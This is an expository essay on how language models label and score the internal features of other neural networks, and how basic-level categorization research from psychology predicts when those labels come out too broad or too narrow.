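# Broad and narrow labels in automated explanations of neural network features

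## Features, their labels, and two ways a label can miss

Automated interpretability uses language models to describe, in ordinary words, what the internal parts of other neural networks respond to. One model reads passages that activate a given part and writes a short description of what they have in common. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a survey of the field, gives "legal clauses" and "references to the 1980s" as examples of such descriptions. Another model then tests the description on other passages. Researchers want these descriptions because nobody can read a network's numbers directly, and a readable index of what a model represents would help people decide whether to trust it.

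A label can be plainly wrong, or it can name the right kind of thing at the wrong breadth, as when "animals" is used for a feature that responds only to pets. The second mistake is easy to overlook because "animals" is true of every picture of a dog or cat used to check the label.

### Features and dictionaries

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations. A feature is a single number computed inside the network that rises on some inputs, and researchers say it fires when it rises. The most obvious candidates for features are neurons, the individual units of a layer. GPT-2 XL, the older OpenAI model used in much of the early work, has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 in total.

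Neurons are awkward things to describe. Many of them respond to several unrelated kinds of input, a property known as polysemanticity. Feldhus and Kopf put this down to the way models store a vast number of concepts as combinations of neurons, so that no single neuron belongs to one concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the mixing. It is a second, much simpler network that takes the activations at one point in the model, a vector x, and rewrites them as a sum of a few units from a large dictionary:

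f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line compares x with one stored pattern for each dictionary entry and sets every negative result to zero. The results form the list f, and each number in it is a feature. The second line reconstructs x as x̂ by adding up the directions of the non-zero features, each weighted by its feature's value. In the standard version, training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁ as small as possible. The squared term penalises a poor reconstruction, the other term penalises switching on many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. According to *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), training usually leaves fewer than 1% of the features non-zero on any one input.

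Nothing in this training refers to words or concepts, so a finished dictionary is a numbered list of features without names, and there is no reference list of correct names. Kim and colleagues report that dictionaries typically have 16,384 to 262,144 features, and that studies relying on manual inspection usually stop at about a hundred. At five minutes a feature, labelling the larger of those dictionaries would take one person about eleven years of full-time work. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a far larger one, with 16 million features, on the activations of GPT-4. Machine labelling makes such numbers manageable. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open-source tools for the job, estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1, against roughly $200,000 by earlier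 methods.

### One feature through the pipeline

The procedure has three steps. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates them on a real SAE feature.

They first ran a sample of 10 million tokens through the model and recorded where each feature fired. The illustrated feature fired in passages such as "were forced to retreat", "want to quickly circle back" and "a return of responsibility". Other features provide fewer examples. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B, an average of 30% of the features in a layer fired no more than 200 times in the sample, and 15% never fired.

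A language model called the explainer then writes the label. Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B and showed it 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the firing tokens marked and their activation strengths listed after each passage. For this feature, it wrote a label about prepositions and verbs denoting "directional movement or change, often indicating a return, reversal, or shift". The label's opening words cover movement in general, but the passages quoted above are all about going back. A reader who took those opening words at face value would expect the feature to fire on "advance" and "climb" too.

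In the last step, a scorer, also a language model, receives the label and a set of passages, only some of which activate the feature. It uses the label to predict where the feature fires, without seeing the activations. Software then compares these predictions with the record from the first step, and the label scores high if they match closely.

Recent work follows the same procedure with different numbers of examples. For each feature, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the explainer up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the activation range. The test uses up to 50 examples where the feature fires and 50 random ones where it doesn't, plus a harder set of up to 50 where it doesn't fire but a similar feature does. Two models write labels, and each tests the other's. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan,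 McDougall and colleagues, 2026) uses ten documents to write a label of at most 20 words and 50 to check it. The same small Gemini model writes and checks the labels.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Scorers do one of several tasks, of which simulation is the oldest. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced it in an OpenAI project that had GPT-4 label every neuron in GPT-2 XL. According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), the OpenAI team passed 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and gave GPT-4 the five with the highest activation for each neuron. GPT-4 wrote a label, then used it to predict the neuron's activation at every token of excerpts it had not seen. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual activations,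 which is 1 when the two rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relation. Most labels scored poorly. Feldhus and Kopf note that only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons reached 0.8.

Paulo and colleagues introduced detection and fuzzing in 2024. They argued that an SAE feature is zero almost all the time, so a label is useful mainly for distinguishing passages that activate the feature from those that don't, and less for predicting exact activation strengths. In detection, the scorer reads whole, unmarked passages and picks out those that activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens are marked, and the scorer judges whether they are the activating ones. It should answer "no" if even one token is marked wrongly. Both tasks need only a short answer per passage, and Paulo and colleagues found them at least five times cheaper than simulation.

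The same label can score well on fuzzing and poorly on detection. One feature in the Gemma dictionary fires on "is" in sentences like "This is needed because Magento", and its label describes linking verbs that add some detail about the subject, usually in formal or descriptive prose. The label scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. Fuzzing marks the "is", so the scorer could confirm that it was a linking verb. For detection, the scorer had to find the right sentences, without marks, among many that also contain linking verbs, and the label was too vague about context to help.

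Papers also compute these scores differently. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) defines the detection and fuzzing scores as balanced accuracy, the average of the scorer's success rates on firing and silent items. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) instead reports the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the scorer ranks a random firing item above a random silent one. It also describes fuzzing as a task in which tokens are masked and the scorer guesses whether the hidden original would activate the feature. Fuzzing scores from different papers may therefore measure different things.

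### A label and a feature as two sets

Treating both the label and the feature as sets of inputs makes breadth measurable. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) treats the label "years between 2000 and 2003" as a set of strings that includes "2001" and "the year before 2002". The claim that this label explains a neuron then means that the neuron fires on all of those strings and on no others. A label's extension is the set of inputs it applies to, and a feature's extension is the set of inputs it fires on.

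Neither set has an exact boundary. A feature's extension depends on a cutoff. Huang and colleagues count any activation above zero, while other researchers count only the strongest few per cent, and a higher cutoff makes the same feature look narrower. A label's extension depends on how someone reads the words. Huang and colleagues had to decide whether "between 2000 and 2003" includes the two end years, and chose to include them. The detection prompt of Paulo and colleagues contains a worked example with the label "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". Its answer key marks a sentence about a tackle and a guard as a match but not one about a defensive end, which would be hard to derive from the label.

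With those reservations, let L be the set of inputs that a label covers and F the set on which the feature fires. Two ratios then capture the two ways of getting the breadth wrong:

- Recall = |L ∩ F| / |F|. Of the inputs on which the feature fires, this is the share that the label covers. A label that is too narrow lowers it.
- Precision = |L ∩ F| / |L|. Of the inputs that the label covers, this is the share on which the feature fires. A label that is too broad lowers it.

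Intersection over union, |L ∩ F| / |L ∪ F|, combines them. It is the number of inputs in both sets divided by the number in at least one, and it equals 1 only when the two sets are identical.

Researchers use the word "sensitivity" for both ratios. Huang and colleagues and Gao and colleagues use recall and precision as above, treating the label as a prediction about the feature. Paulo and colleagues call a label's recall its "sensitivity". Other researchers hold the concept fixed and ask how reliably the feature responds to it. They use "sensitivity" for the share of relevant inputs on which the feature fires, which is the label's precision. A report of "low sensitivity" can therefore mean that the label is too narrow (low recall) or too broad (low precision).

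Specificity, the share of silent inputs that a label correctly leaves out, can also cause confusion. For rare features, it can be high even when precision is low. Suppose a feature fires on 100 passages in a million, and its label covers those 100 and 900 others. The label then has a specificity of 99.9% but a precision of 10%.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an example with six images, which show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron fires only on the first three, so its correct label is "pet". Four candidate labels score as follows.

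| Label | Images it covers | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a feature whose correct label is "pet", recall also gives a perfect score to "animal", which is too broad, and precision also gives one to "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow. Only intersection over union gives "pet" alone the highest score. Oikarinen and colleagues use this observation to build tests of scoring measures.

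The scores for "animal" also depend on which images are in the set. Without the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, "animal" would cover exactly the three images on which the neuron fires, and would score 1 on every measure. If three more wild animals were added to the original set, its precision and intersection over union would both drop to 0.33, while the scores for "dog" would not change. A test can reveal that a label is too broad only if it includes inputs that the label covers but that do not activate the feature. The activating inputs, which every pipeline collects first, can be enough to show that a label is too narrow.

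### Too broad, too narrow, or both

Labels usually become too broad because they leave out context. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires on flying birds but is labeled "bird". Every image that activates the neuron contains a bird, so the label has perfect recall, but its precision is lower because perched birds also fit the label and don't activate the neuron. The best-known example in a language model, from the project of Bills and colleagues, is a feature that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". Gao and colleagues recount that an explanation covering every instance of "stop" still earned a high simulation score. Kim and colleagues use the term "missed context" for labels that omit a shared topic, domain or tone. They treat this as a fault of the explainer, separate from the case where the feature itself fires without any coherent pattern.

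SAE features provide further examples. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features and their labels, labeled one feature as web development instructions. *SAEExplainer* (2026) traces the same feature to the Dart programming language, particularly objects such as package:flutter. Texts written to fit the Neuronpedia label did not activate the feature. Another feature had a label about third-person singular verbs, but its actual trigger was the word "Hates" in film titles. *SAEExplainer* treats this second label as a hallucination, a plausible but spurious concept. It looks more like an extreme case of breadth, since "hates" is a third-person singular verb and the label also covers all the others.

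People also leave context out of their labels. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features labelled by human experts and found that 101 had the label "plural nouns". For some of these, the expert had noted separately that the feature fires in "algebra contexts" or "scientific contexts", but the label didn't include this.

A label that is too narrow often belongs to a feature with several meanings. Oikarinen and colleagues model such a feature as one concept OR another, so a label that names only one concept misses some of the feature's activations. Suppose a feature fires on all 60 passages about chess in a collection, all 40 about knitting, and nothing else. The label "chess" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.6. But a feature with several meanings doesn't have to get a narrow label. "Chess or knitting" would have a precision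 and recall of 1. "Hobbies" would also have a recall of 1, but its precision would drop with each passage about stamps or fishing.

A label can also be both too broad and too narrow. Huang and colleagues tested the label "days of the week" on a GPT-2 XL neuron. The neuron fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", so the label was too broad. It also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence, so the label was too narrow. Across 300 labels, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8, average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. These two figures are only roughly comparable because the test sentences came from different sources. A language model wrote the sentences that tested whether labels were too broad, while the sentences that tested for omissions came from searching a large corpus for tokens that made the neurons fire. Still, on average, half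 of the cases in which a neuron fired fell outside its label, which would be unexpected if excess breadth were the only problem.

Most researchers who comment on this nevertheless complain that labels are too broad. Leo Gao, who found the "don't stop" neuron, was also the first in the OpenAI project to notice that its explanations were too broad, and Gao and colleagues later warned that the problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and their features become more specific. Feldhus and Kopf likewise say that language models often produce overly broad or generic summaries. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, report that labels tend to be overly broad and also fail to allow for several meanings, two problems that can move recall and precision in opposite directions. Do the usual ways of choosing examples, writing labels and scoring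 them bias labels towards being too broad or too narrow, and is the bias the same for a neuron with many meanings as for an SAE feature with a single narrow one?

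## The level at which people name things

Labeling a feature requires choosing how general a word to use, as people do whenever they name something. The seat beside a kitchen table can correctly be called a kitchen chair, a chair or a piece of furniture, but nearly everyone says "chair". Psychologists call this preferred middle level the basic level. Wider categories such as "furniture" are superordinate, and narrower ones such as "kitchen chair" are subordinate. The research behind these terms is about people, and mostly about everyday objects, so it can suggest which errors to look for in feature labels but can't show that those errors occur.

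### The basic-level experiments

*Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (Rosch, Mervis and colleagues, 1976) describes twelve experiments, most of them with psychology students. They started from nine taxonomies: musical instruments, fruit, tools, clothing, furniture, vehicles, trees, fish and birds. Each taxonomy had three levels, and together they contained 90 names. For example, "furniture" included "table", "lamp" and "chair", and "chair" included "kitchen chair" and "living room chair".

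Each of 200 students received nine names from a single level and had 90 seconds per name to list attributes of the thing named, such as "has legs" or "you sit on it". (Many psychologists call these attributes "features", but they are unrelated to the features of a network.) Twenty students saw each name, and an attribute counted if at least six of them listed it. Seven judges then corrected the lists, adding or removing an attribute only when all seven agreed.

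In the next experiment, students described step by step the body movements they make when they use each thing. A movement counted if at least four of the 20 students given the thing's name listed it at the same point in the same activity. The table gives the number of attributes and movements that members of a category share, averaged over the categories at each level.

| Taxonomy | Attributes, superordinate | Attributes, basic | Attributes, subordinate | Movements, superordinate | Movements, basic | Movements, subordinate |
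|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musical instruments | 1 | 8.3 | 8.7 | 0 | 16.7 | 16.2 |
| Fruit | 3 | 8.3 | 9.5 | 4 | 21.3 | 20.5 |
| Tools | 3 | 8.7 | 9.2 | 2 | 19.2 | 18.0 |
| Clothing | 2 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 2 | 19.0 | 19.2 |
| Furniture | 0 | 7.0 | 7.8 | 1 | 11.7 | 12.3 |
| Vehicles | 1 | 11.7 | 16.8 | 1 | 18.0 | 18.2 |

Both counts rise sharply from the superordinate to the basic level and then mostly flatten, although the number of attributes for vehicles keeps rising. The judges left "furniture" with no attributes. "Chair" had several, including legs, a seat, a back and arms, and "kitchen chair" added none. The only movement students agreed on for furniture in general was scanning it with their eyes.

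Trees, fish and birds are missing from the table because their results were different. Anthropologists had found that people in many societies classify plants and animals chiefly at the level of "oak" or "trout", and Rosch and colleagues expected their students to do the same. Instead, the basic categories seemed to be "tree", "fish" and "bird". The judges credited birds in general with 14 attributes and particular kinds, such as eagles and sparrows, with an average of only 16. Rosch and colleagues thought this was probably because the students lived in a city and knew little about how one kind of tree or fish differs from another.

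Attribute lists might reflect the words people know more than the things themselves, so the team also compared shapes. They traced photographs of objects, scaled the outlines to the same size, laid one over another and computed the ratio of shared to unshared area. For 15 of 16 basic categories, members overlapped more with each other than with other things from the same superordinate category. For example, a shirt matched another shirt better than it matched a shoe. Going down another level, from two cars to two sports cars, raised the overlap much less. Students who saw an outline drawn midway between two objects from the same basic category named it correctly 78% of the time. When the two objects came from different basic categories, such as a chair and a bed, students did no better than chance at picking the superordinate category unless they recognised one of the objects.

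People also recognise things fastest at the basic level. Students who heard a name and then saw a matching picture took 535 milliseconds to confirm a basic name, 591 for a superordinate name and 659 for a subordinate one. Three-year-olds already show this preference. When asked which two of three pictures showed the same kind of thing, they succeeded 99% of the time when the pair was two cats, for instance, but only 55% of the time when it was a cat and a dog.

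The naming experiment comes closest to writing a label. Students wrote a name under each picture in a packet. The smallest packet had nine pictures, one from each taxonomy, so "furniture" would have been enough to tell the chair from everything else. The largest had all 54 pictures, including both kinds of chair, which only a subordinate name could tell apart. The packet made almost no difference to the level of the names students wrote. Out of 1,618 names, 1,595 were basic, 14 were subordinate and one was superordinate.

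Ignorance of the other names doesn't explain this, because other students made no mistakes when judging superordinate names and few when judging subordinate ones. Nor did people just pick the more common word, since the superordinate name was more frequent in written English in nine of the 15 cases Rosch and colleagues could compare. But the students weren't naming things for a listener, so the experiment shows which name people choose by default and gives little evidence of which they choose when a listener needs to find the right chair.

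### Why a middle level wins

Rosch and colleagues explained the basic level through cue validity, the probability that a thing belongs to a category given that it has some attribute, or P(category | attribute). For example, the cue validity of wings for "bird" is the share of winged things that are birds. A category whose attributes have high cue validity is easy to tell from other categories.

Cue validity, P(category | attribute), can't pick out a middle level by itself, an objection that Corter and Gluck (1992) credit to the psychologist Gregory Murphy in *Explaining Basic Categories*. If a category c lies wholly inside a wider category d, everything in c with attribute f is also in d, so P(d | f) is at least as large as P(c | f). For example, every winged bird is also a winged animal, so a winged thing is at least as likely to be an animal as a bird. Cue validity therefore never falls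 when a category gets wider, just as a label's recall never falls when its wording gets wider, and the widest category always scores at least as high as any other. The reverse probability, P(attribute | category), is usually highest for the narrowest category, since a robin is more certain to fly than a bird in general.

Rosch and colleagues knew about this problem. They explain in a footnote that they define a whole category's cue validity as a sum over its attributes, which isn't a probability and can exceed 1. A small example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose there are only eight animals: two robins, two sparrows, two trout and two carp. All eight share one attribute, such as moving about. The birds share three more attributes, the fish share three others, and each species has one of its own.

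A category's total cue validity is the sum of the cue validities of the attributes that all its members share. "Animal" has only one such attribute, moving about, which scores 1. "Bird" scores 0.5 for moving about, since half of the things that move are birds, and 1 for each of the three bird attributes, which makes 3.5. "Robin" scores 0.25 for moving about, 0.5 for each bird attribute and 1 for its own mark, which makes 2.75. "Bird" has the highest total because the three bird attributes don't count towards "animal", since fish lack them, and not because any single cue becomes less valid. If the sums are divided by the number of attributes, the averages are 1 for "animal", 0.875 for "bird" and 0.55 for "robin", so the widest category again scores highest.

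Corter and Gluck's own measure, category utility, starts from what a category name is good for, namely predicting what a thing is like. Imagine someone who has to guess whether an unseen item has attribute f and knows only that a share P(f) of all items have it. Corter and Gluck assume that people say "yes" as often as the attribute occurs, a habit that psychologists have observed in guessing experiments. The guesser then says "yes" with probability P(f) and is right with probability P(f), so the chance of correctly guessing that the attribute is present is P(f)². If the guesser learns that the item belongs to category c, this chance becomes P(f | c)². Category utility adds up the gain over all attributes and multiplies it by how often the category comes up:

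CU(c) = P(c) [Σ P(f | c)² − Σ P(f)²]

Among the eight animals, one attribute has a probability of 1, six have 0.5, and the four species marks have 0.25 each, so the sum of P(f)² is 1 + 6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.0625 = 2.75. For a bird, four attributes are certain and the marks of robins and sparrows have a probability of 0.5 each, so the sum is 4 + 2 × 0.25 = 4.5. For a robin, five attributes are certain, so the sum is 5.

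| Category | Share of the population | Expected correct guesses with the category known | Without it | Category utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 1 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 0 |
| bird | 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.75 | 0.875 |
| robin | 0.25 | 5 | 2.75 | 0.56 |

"Robin" allows slightly better guesses than "bird" but applies to half as many animals. "Animal" applies to all of them, so it gives the guesser no information. These scores count only correct guesses that an attribute is present. Also counting correct guesses that an attribute is absent would double the scores of "bird" and "robin" and leave the order unchanged.

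Corter and Gluck tried the measure on three of the taxonomies from 1976. The average utility was 1.13 for basic categories and 0.69 for subordinate ones in fruit, 1.37 and 0.71 in musical instruments, and 1.54 and 0.84 in furniture. An older proposal, which multiplies P(c | f) by P(f | c), gave the superordinate level the highest score in all three, so not every way of balancing the two probabilities identifies the basic level.

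The superordinate categories automatically scored zero because each one was the whole population, as "animal" is in the example. Corter and Gluck therefore added an invented category that had nothing in common with the original one. All three furniture categories and two of the three instruments still scored higher than their superordinates, but "fruit" now scored higher than "apple", "peach" and "grapes". When they let two of fruit's attributes occur in the invented category too, "apple" and "peach" again scored higher than "fruit".

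The example of the eight animals is just as sensitive. Adding eight pieces of furniture whose attributes follow the same pattern, but which share none with the animals, leaves "bird" ahead of "animal" by 0.78 to 0.69. Then giving all the animals a second common attribute, and doing the same for the furniture, puts "animal" ahead by 0.94 to 0.91. So the most useful level for any category depends on what else in the population it must be distinguished from.

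Rosch later acknowledged a further problem with the attributes themselves in *Principles of Categorization*. "Seat" hardly makes sense as an attribute unless one already knows what a chair is, and a piano is "large" only by the standards of furniture. People's lists may therefore partly reflect the categories they are supposed to explain. Using invented objects avoids some of this problem. Corter and Gluck describe an experiment in which students learned names for made-up tools at three levels, then confirmed names fastest at the middle level, where category utility was also highest. Because the tools were invented, neither years of use nor childhood learning could have produced that advantage.

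Tversky and Hemenway (1984), in *Objects, Parts, and Categories*, offer a different explanation, based on the parts of objects. They sorted the attribute lists of Rosch and colleagues and found that parts, such as handles and legs, made up 20% of the attributes at the superordinate level, 64% at the basic level and 60% at the subordinate level. An object's parts largely determine its shape and how people handle it, which would explain why shapes, movements and attribute lists all point to the same level.

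Murphy (1991), in *Parts in object concepts*, tested whether a basic level needs parts, using coloured rectangular patterns that differed in size, colour, edging and texture but had almost no parts in the ordinary sense. A basic level still appeared. In other experiments, such non-part information could strengthen or remove the basic level's advantage. Murphy prefers to explain the basic level by two properties together. A basic category is informative, because its members have much in common, and distinctive, because it differs clearly from its neighbours. Subordinate categories are informative but too similar to each other, while superordinate categories are distinctive but not very informative. This account is also easier than a parts-based one to extend to things without physical parts, which include most of what a language model reads about.

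### Typical members and uncertain borders

A name fits some members of its category better than others, so choosing a level doesn't settle which things the name covers. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) looked for the source of these differences, using 20 members of each of six superordinate categories. The furniture items ranged from chairs and sofas, which people had rated as very good examples, to vases and telephones, which they had rated as poor ones. These ratings measure an item's typicality.

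Students then listed the attributes of each item. Each attribute was worth one point for every item in the category that had it, so an attribute shared by 15 of the 20 pieces of furniture was worth 15 points. An item's score was the total for all its attributes. Rosch and Mervis called this family resemblance, after Wittgenstein's idea that the things a word refers to can be linked by overlapping similarities without all sharing any one feature. The ranking of items by this score closely matched their ranking by typicality, with correlations from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. The result also held within basic categories, with correlations of 0.69 for pictures of lamps and 0.94 for pictures of cars.

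In four of the six superordinate categories, only one attribute was true of all 20 items, and in the other two, none was. But the five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes, while the five least typical shared two. For fruit, the numbers were 16 and 0.

Participants in the study, and audiences who heard about it, often insisted that all members of a category must share many attributes, even when they couldn't name one without a counterexample. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people think of the best examples when they hear a category name, and those examples do have a lot in common. Anyone who describes a category from its best examples can make the same mistake, because a description that fits all of those examples may not fit other members.

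People disagree about whether borderline items belong to a category. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 students whether each of 540 items belonged to a given category, and repeated the questions in a second session. The students agreed with each other, and with their own earlier answers, that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't. For moderately typical items, such as bookends, they disagreed with each other and often changed their own answers between sessions. McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories are fuzzy sets, with no clear line between members and non-members.

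In *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, Hampton reanalysed their data and found that the chance of a "yes" rose strongly with typicality, though with systematic exceptions. Some of these exceptions arose because other things affected the typicality ratings, for example unfamiliarity with an item or associations unrelated to membership. Typicality is therefore a good but imperfect guide to whether people will count something as a member. Rosch also warns that typicality judgements do not show that people store a single ideal example of each category, or show how they decide what belongs.

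Fuzzy category boundaries cause little trouble in everyday speech. Rosch borrows Wittgenstein's comparison to two neighbours, who usually know whose land they are standing on without knowing exactly where the boundary runs. A feature label needs to be more precise, because people will use it to predict whether the feature fires on a particular input, and that input may well be a borderline case.

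### When people choose a finer name

The basic level can vary with a person's knowledge. One of the students in the 1976 experiments had been an aircraft mechanic. For most students, "airplane" was a basic category, but he could list many more attributes for particular types of plane. He also pictured planes from underneath, where the engines are.

Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, systematically studied such differences in dog and bird experts with at least ten years' experience. Each group served as novices for the other's animals. In their own field, the experts listed about as many new attributes for names like "robin" or "collie" as for "bird" or "dog". Outside it, they listed far fewer for the narrower names, as the students in the 1976 study had.

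Twelve experts of each kind then named pictures of four birds, four dogs and 78 other things as quickly as they could. The experts used subordinate names on 57% of trials in their own field, compared with 21% in the other group's field. The shift was much stronger for bird experts, who used names like "robin" for 74% of the birds, than for dog experts, who used names like "beagle" for 40% of the dogs. Tanaka and Taylor think this is because birdwatchers spend their time telling species apart, while people who train or breed dogs tend to work with one or two breeds. If they are right, the names people use depend on their habits as well as their knowledge.

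Response times fit the same pattern. Bird experts took 635 milliseconds to confirm the name of a species and 616 to confirm "bird". For dogs, the same people took 731 milliseconds to confirm a breed and 638 to confirm "dog". Expertise closed most of the gap but didn't make the narrower name clearly faster. Tanaka and Taylor therefore don't think experts acquire a second basic level. "Dog" remains the widest category whose members look alike, even to a breeder, but the narrower names become easier to recall.

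Unusual members of a category are another exception. In research that Tanaka and Taylor review, people confirm that a penguin is a penguin faster than they confirm that it is a bird, whereas for a typical bird "bird" is faster. A penguin differs so much from other birds that its own category is distinctive as well as informative. Rosch and colleagues predicted this for penguins and bean bag chairs, and thought it would also affect which names people give. But the evidence here is about speed, which is only an indirect sign of the name someone would choose.

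The names people use also depend on their purpose. Rosch gives the example of a man buying a chair in a furniture shop, who will think and speak about the chairs around him at a finer level than "chair" because that word would not help him choose. The 1976 students also had two kinds of chair in their largest packet, but they wrote "chair" for both. This may be because the buyer has to pick one out, while the students only had to name what they saw. If so, seeing similar things side by side is not enough to make people use finer names, and they also need a reason to tell the things apart.

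### Two predictions for feature labels

Describing a feature from examples also means naming a category, though nobody designed that category to match an English word. A language model may not share the naming habits that psychologists found in people, but if the describer does, two predictions follow.

One prediction is that the label drifts to the basic level, so it would be too broad for a feature narrower than the nearest basic category and too narrow for a wider one. A feature that fires only on passages about sparrows would be labelled "birds", and one that fires on all sorts of furniture might be labelled "chairs" if chairs dominate the examples. For the very specific features of large SAEs, the labels should mostly be too broad, as Gao and colleagues observed. The drift should be smaller if the describer has expert knowledge or has to tell the feature from its neighbours. The prediction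 is less definite for features that track grammar, tone or formatting, because Rosch and colleagues made their specific claims about concrete objects. Their experiments don't establish what the basic level of a verb ending or a legal tone would be.

The other prediction is that the label fits typical cases better than marginal ones. Suppose a feature fires on chairs, tables, rugs and bookends, and its label is "furniture". A reader will correctly expect it to fire on the chairs and tables, but may hesitate over the rugs and rule out the bookends. Another reader, or the same reader on another day, might decide differently. Errors should therefore cluster on inputs that people rate as poor examples of the label's category, and scorers should disagree most about those inputs. A researcher could check this by collecting typicality ratings for the test inputs from people who don't know where the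 feature fires, then comparing the label's error rate on good and poor examples.

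## How the examples and the explainer set the breadth of a label

An explainer receives only some of the passages a feature fires on, usually a few dozen at most, and has to write a label that also covers the rest. The label's breadth depends on which passages the explainer receives and how it tends to describe them.

### The strongest passages or the whole range

Early pipelines showed the explainer the passages on which a feature fired most strongly. In July 2024, EleutherAI compared this with other ways of choosing passages for SAE features from GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B. It generated labels from the top ten, twenty or forty passages, from a sample of the top 200, from a random sample of all passages on which the feature fired, and from a mixture of the top 200 and the whole range. Labels based on the strongest passages were narrow and missed much of what the feature did at lower activations.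 Labels based on the whole range described this weaker activity better.

The test made this result likely. It used five passages from each tenth of the feature's activation range, so labels written from the whole range were tested on the same kind of passage used to write them. EleutherAI gives this as the reason for the result. The test also included only 20 passages where the feature did not fire, chosen at random, and a label that is too broad would seldom cover any of them. The test could therefore detect a label that was too narrow much more easily than one that was too broad.

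Paulo and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier comparison, ran a larger one on features of Gemma 2 9B. They tested each label on 100 firing passages, again spread evenly over the activation range, and 100 random silent ones. The table gives the median scores, where 0.5 is chance. For the embedding score, a small model turns the label and the passages into lists of numbers. The score is high if the label's list is closer to those of the firing passages than to those of the silent ones.

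| Passages shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random sample of the whole range | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each part of the range | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

The differences are small compared with the spread between features. On fuzzing, the middle half of the features scored between 0.64 and 0.83 when the labels were written from the strongest passages, and between 0.69 and 0.87 when they were written from equal numbers of passages from each part of the range. On the embedding score, labels written from the strongest passages even came first. The pattern of errors is more informative. As one would expect of narrower labels, those written from the strongest passages worked better for rejecting silent passages and worse for recognising firing ones, especially those with weak activations.

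Two features show how a label can be too narrow or too broad. For the first, the strongest passages led to a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect, in settings from chemistry to data processing. It scored 0.74 on detection. The whole range led to a label that also included "buff" and "Buffy", the television character, and scored 0.93. For the second feature, the strongest passages led to a label about food, often leftovers, which scored 0.89. The whole range led to a label about words that come before or after prepositions and articles, which describes almost any English sentence and scored 0.54.

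Varied passages can reveal a second meaning, as they did with "Buffy". Suppose a second meaning accounts for a fifth of the passages on which a feature fires, but the feature always fires weakly on them. The passages with the strongest activations would never include it. A random sample of ten would miss it with probability 0.8¹⁰, about 11%, and a random sample of forty would almost never miss it. If the second meaning accounted for only a twentieth of the passages, a sample of ten would miss it 60% of the time and a sample of forty 13% of the time.

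This may partly explain why showing more passages helps a little. Paulo and colleagues found that the median fuzzing score rose from 0.73 with ten passages to 0.76 with forty, then fell to 0.75 with sixty. *FADE* (2025), a study of why feature descriptions fail, also found that labels improved as the explainer was given more passages.

But varied passages also tend to broaden labels. If one phrase has to fit every passage, adding a passage can widen the narrowest suitable category but can't narrow it. "Chair" fits three passages about chairs, but if a fourth is about a rug, the explainer has to use "furniture" or a list. All the passages activate the feature, so they provide little evidence against a broad label. The unmarked words in each passage are examples of what doesn't activate the feature, but they are mostly unrelated words and rarely the near misses that would rule out a broad label.

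Passage length also affects how broad a label is. Paulo and colleagues expected their pipeline, which uses 32-token passages, to do badly on features that depend on longer stretches of text. If a feature fires on "return" only in legal contracts, and 32 tokens are too few to recognise the contract, the explainer can't mention contracts and the label will be too broad.

### How far strong activations resemble prototypes

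The strongest passages influence a label much as chairs and sofas influence people's idea of furniture. That idea fits a vase badly, and the label about buffers likewise described the strongest passages well but missed the others.

The comparison has limits because people judge typicality within a category they already know, while an activation is calculated by comparing the model's internal state with a stored pattern. Text that activates a feature weakly may therefore not be an example of the same concept at all. A vase is arguably furniture, but "Buffy" has only its spelling in common with "buffer".

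Some weak activations may not belong to any concept. EleutherAI observed that weak activations tend to be less related to the "true" feature, particularly in smaller dictionaries. A label that leaves them out has lower recall if every activation above zero counts, but it may still describe the feature better. Whether a label based on the most strongly activating passages is too narrow therefore depends partly on how strong an activation must be to count.

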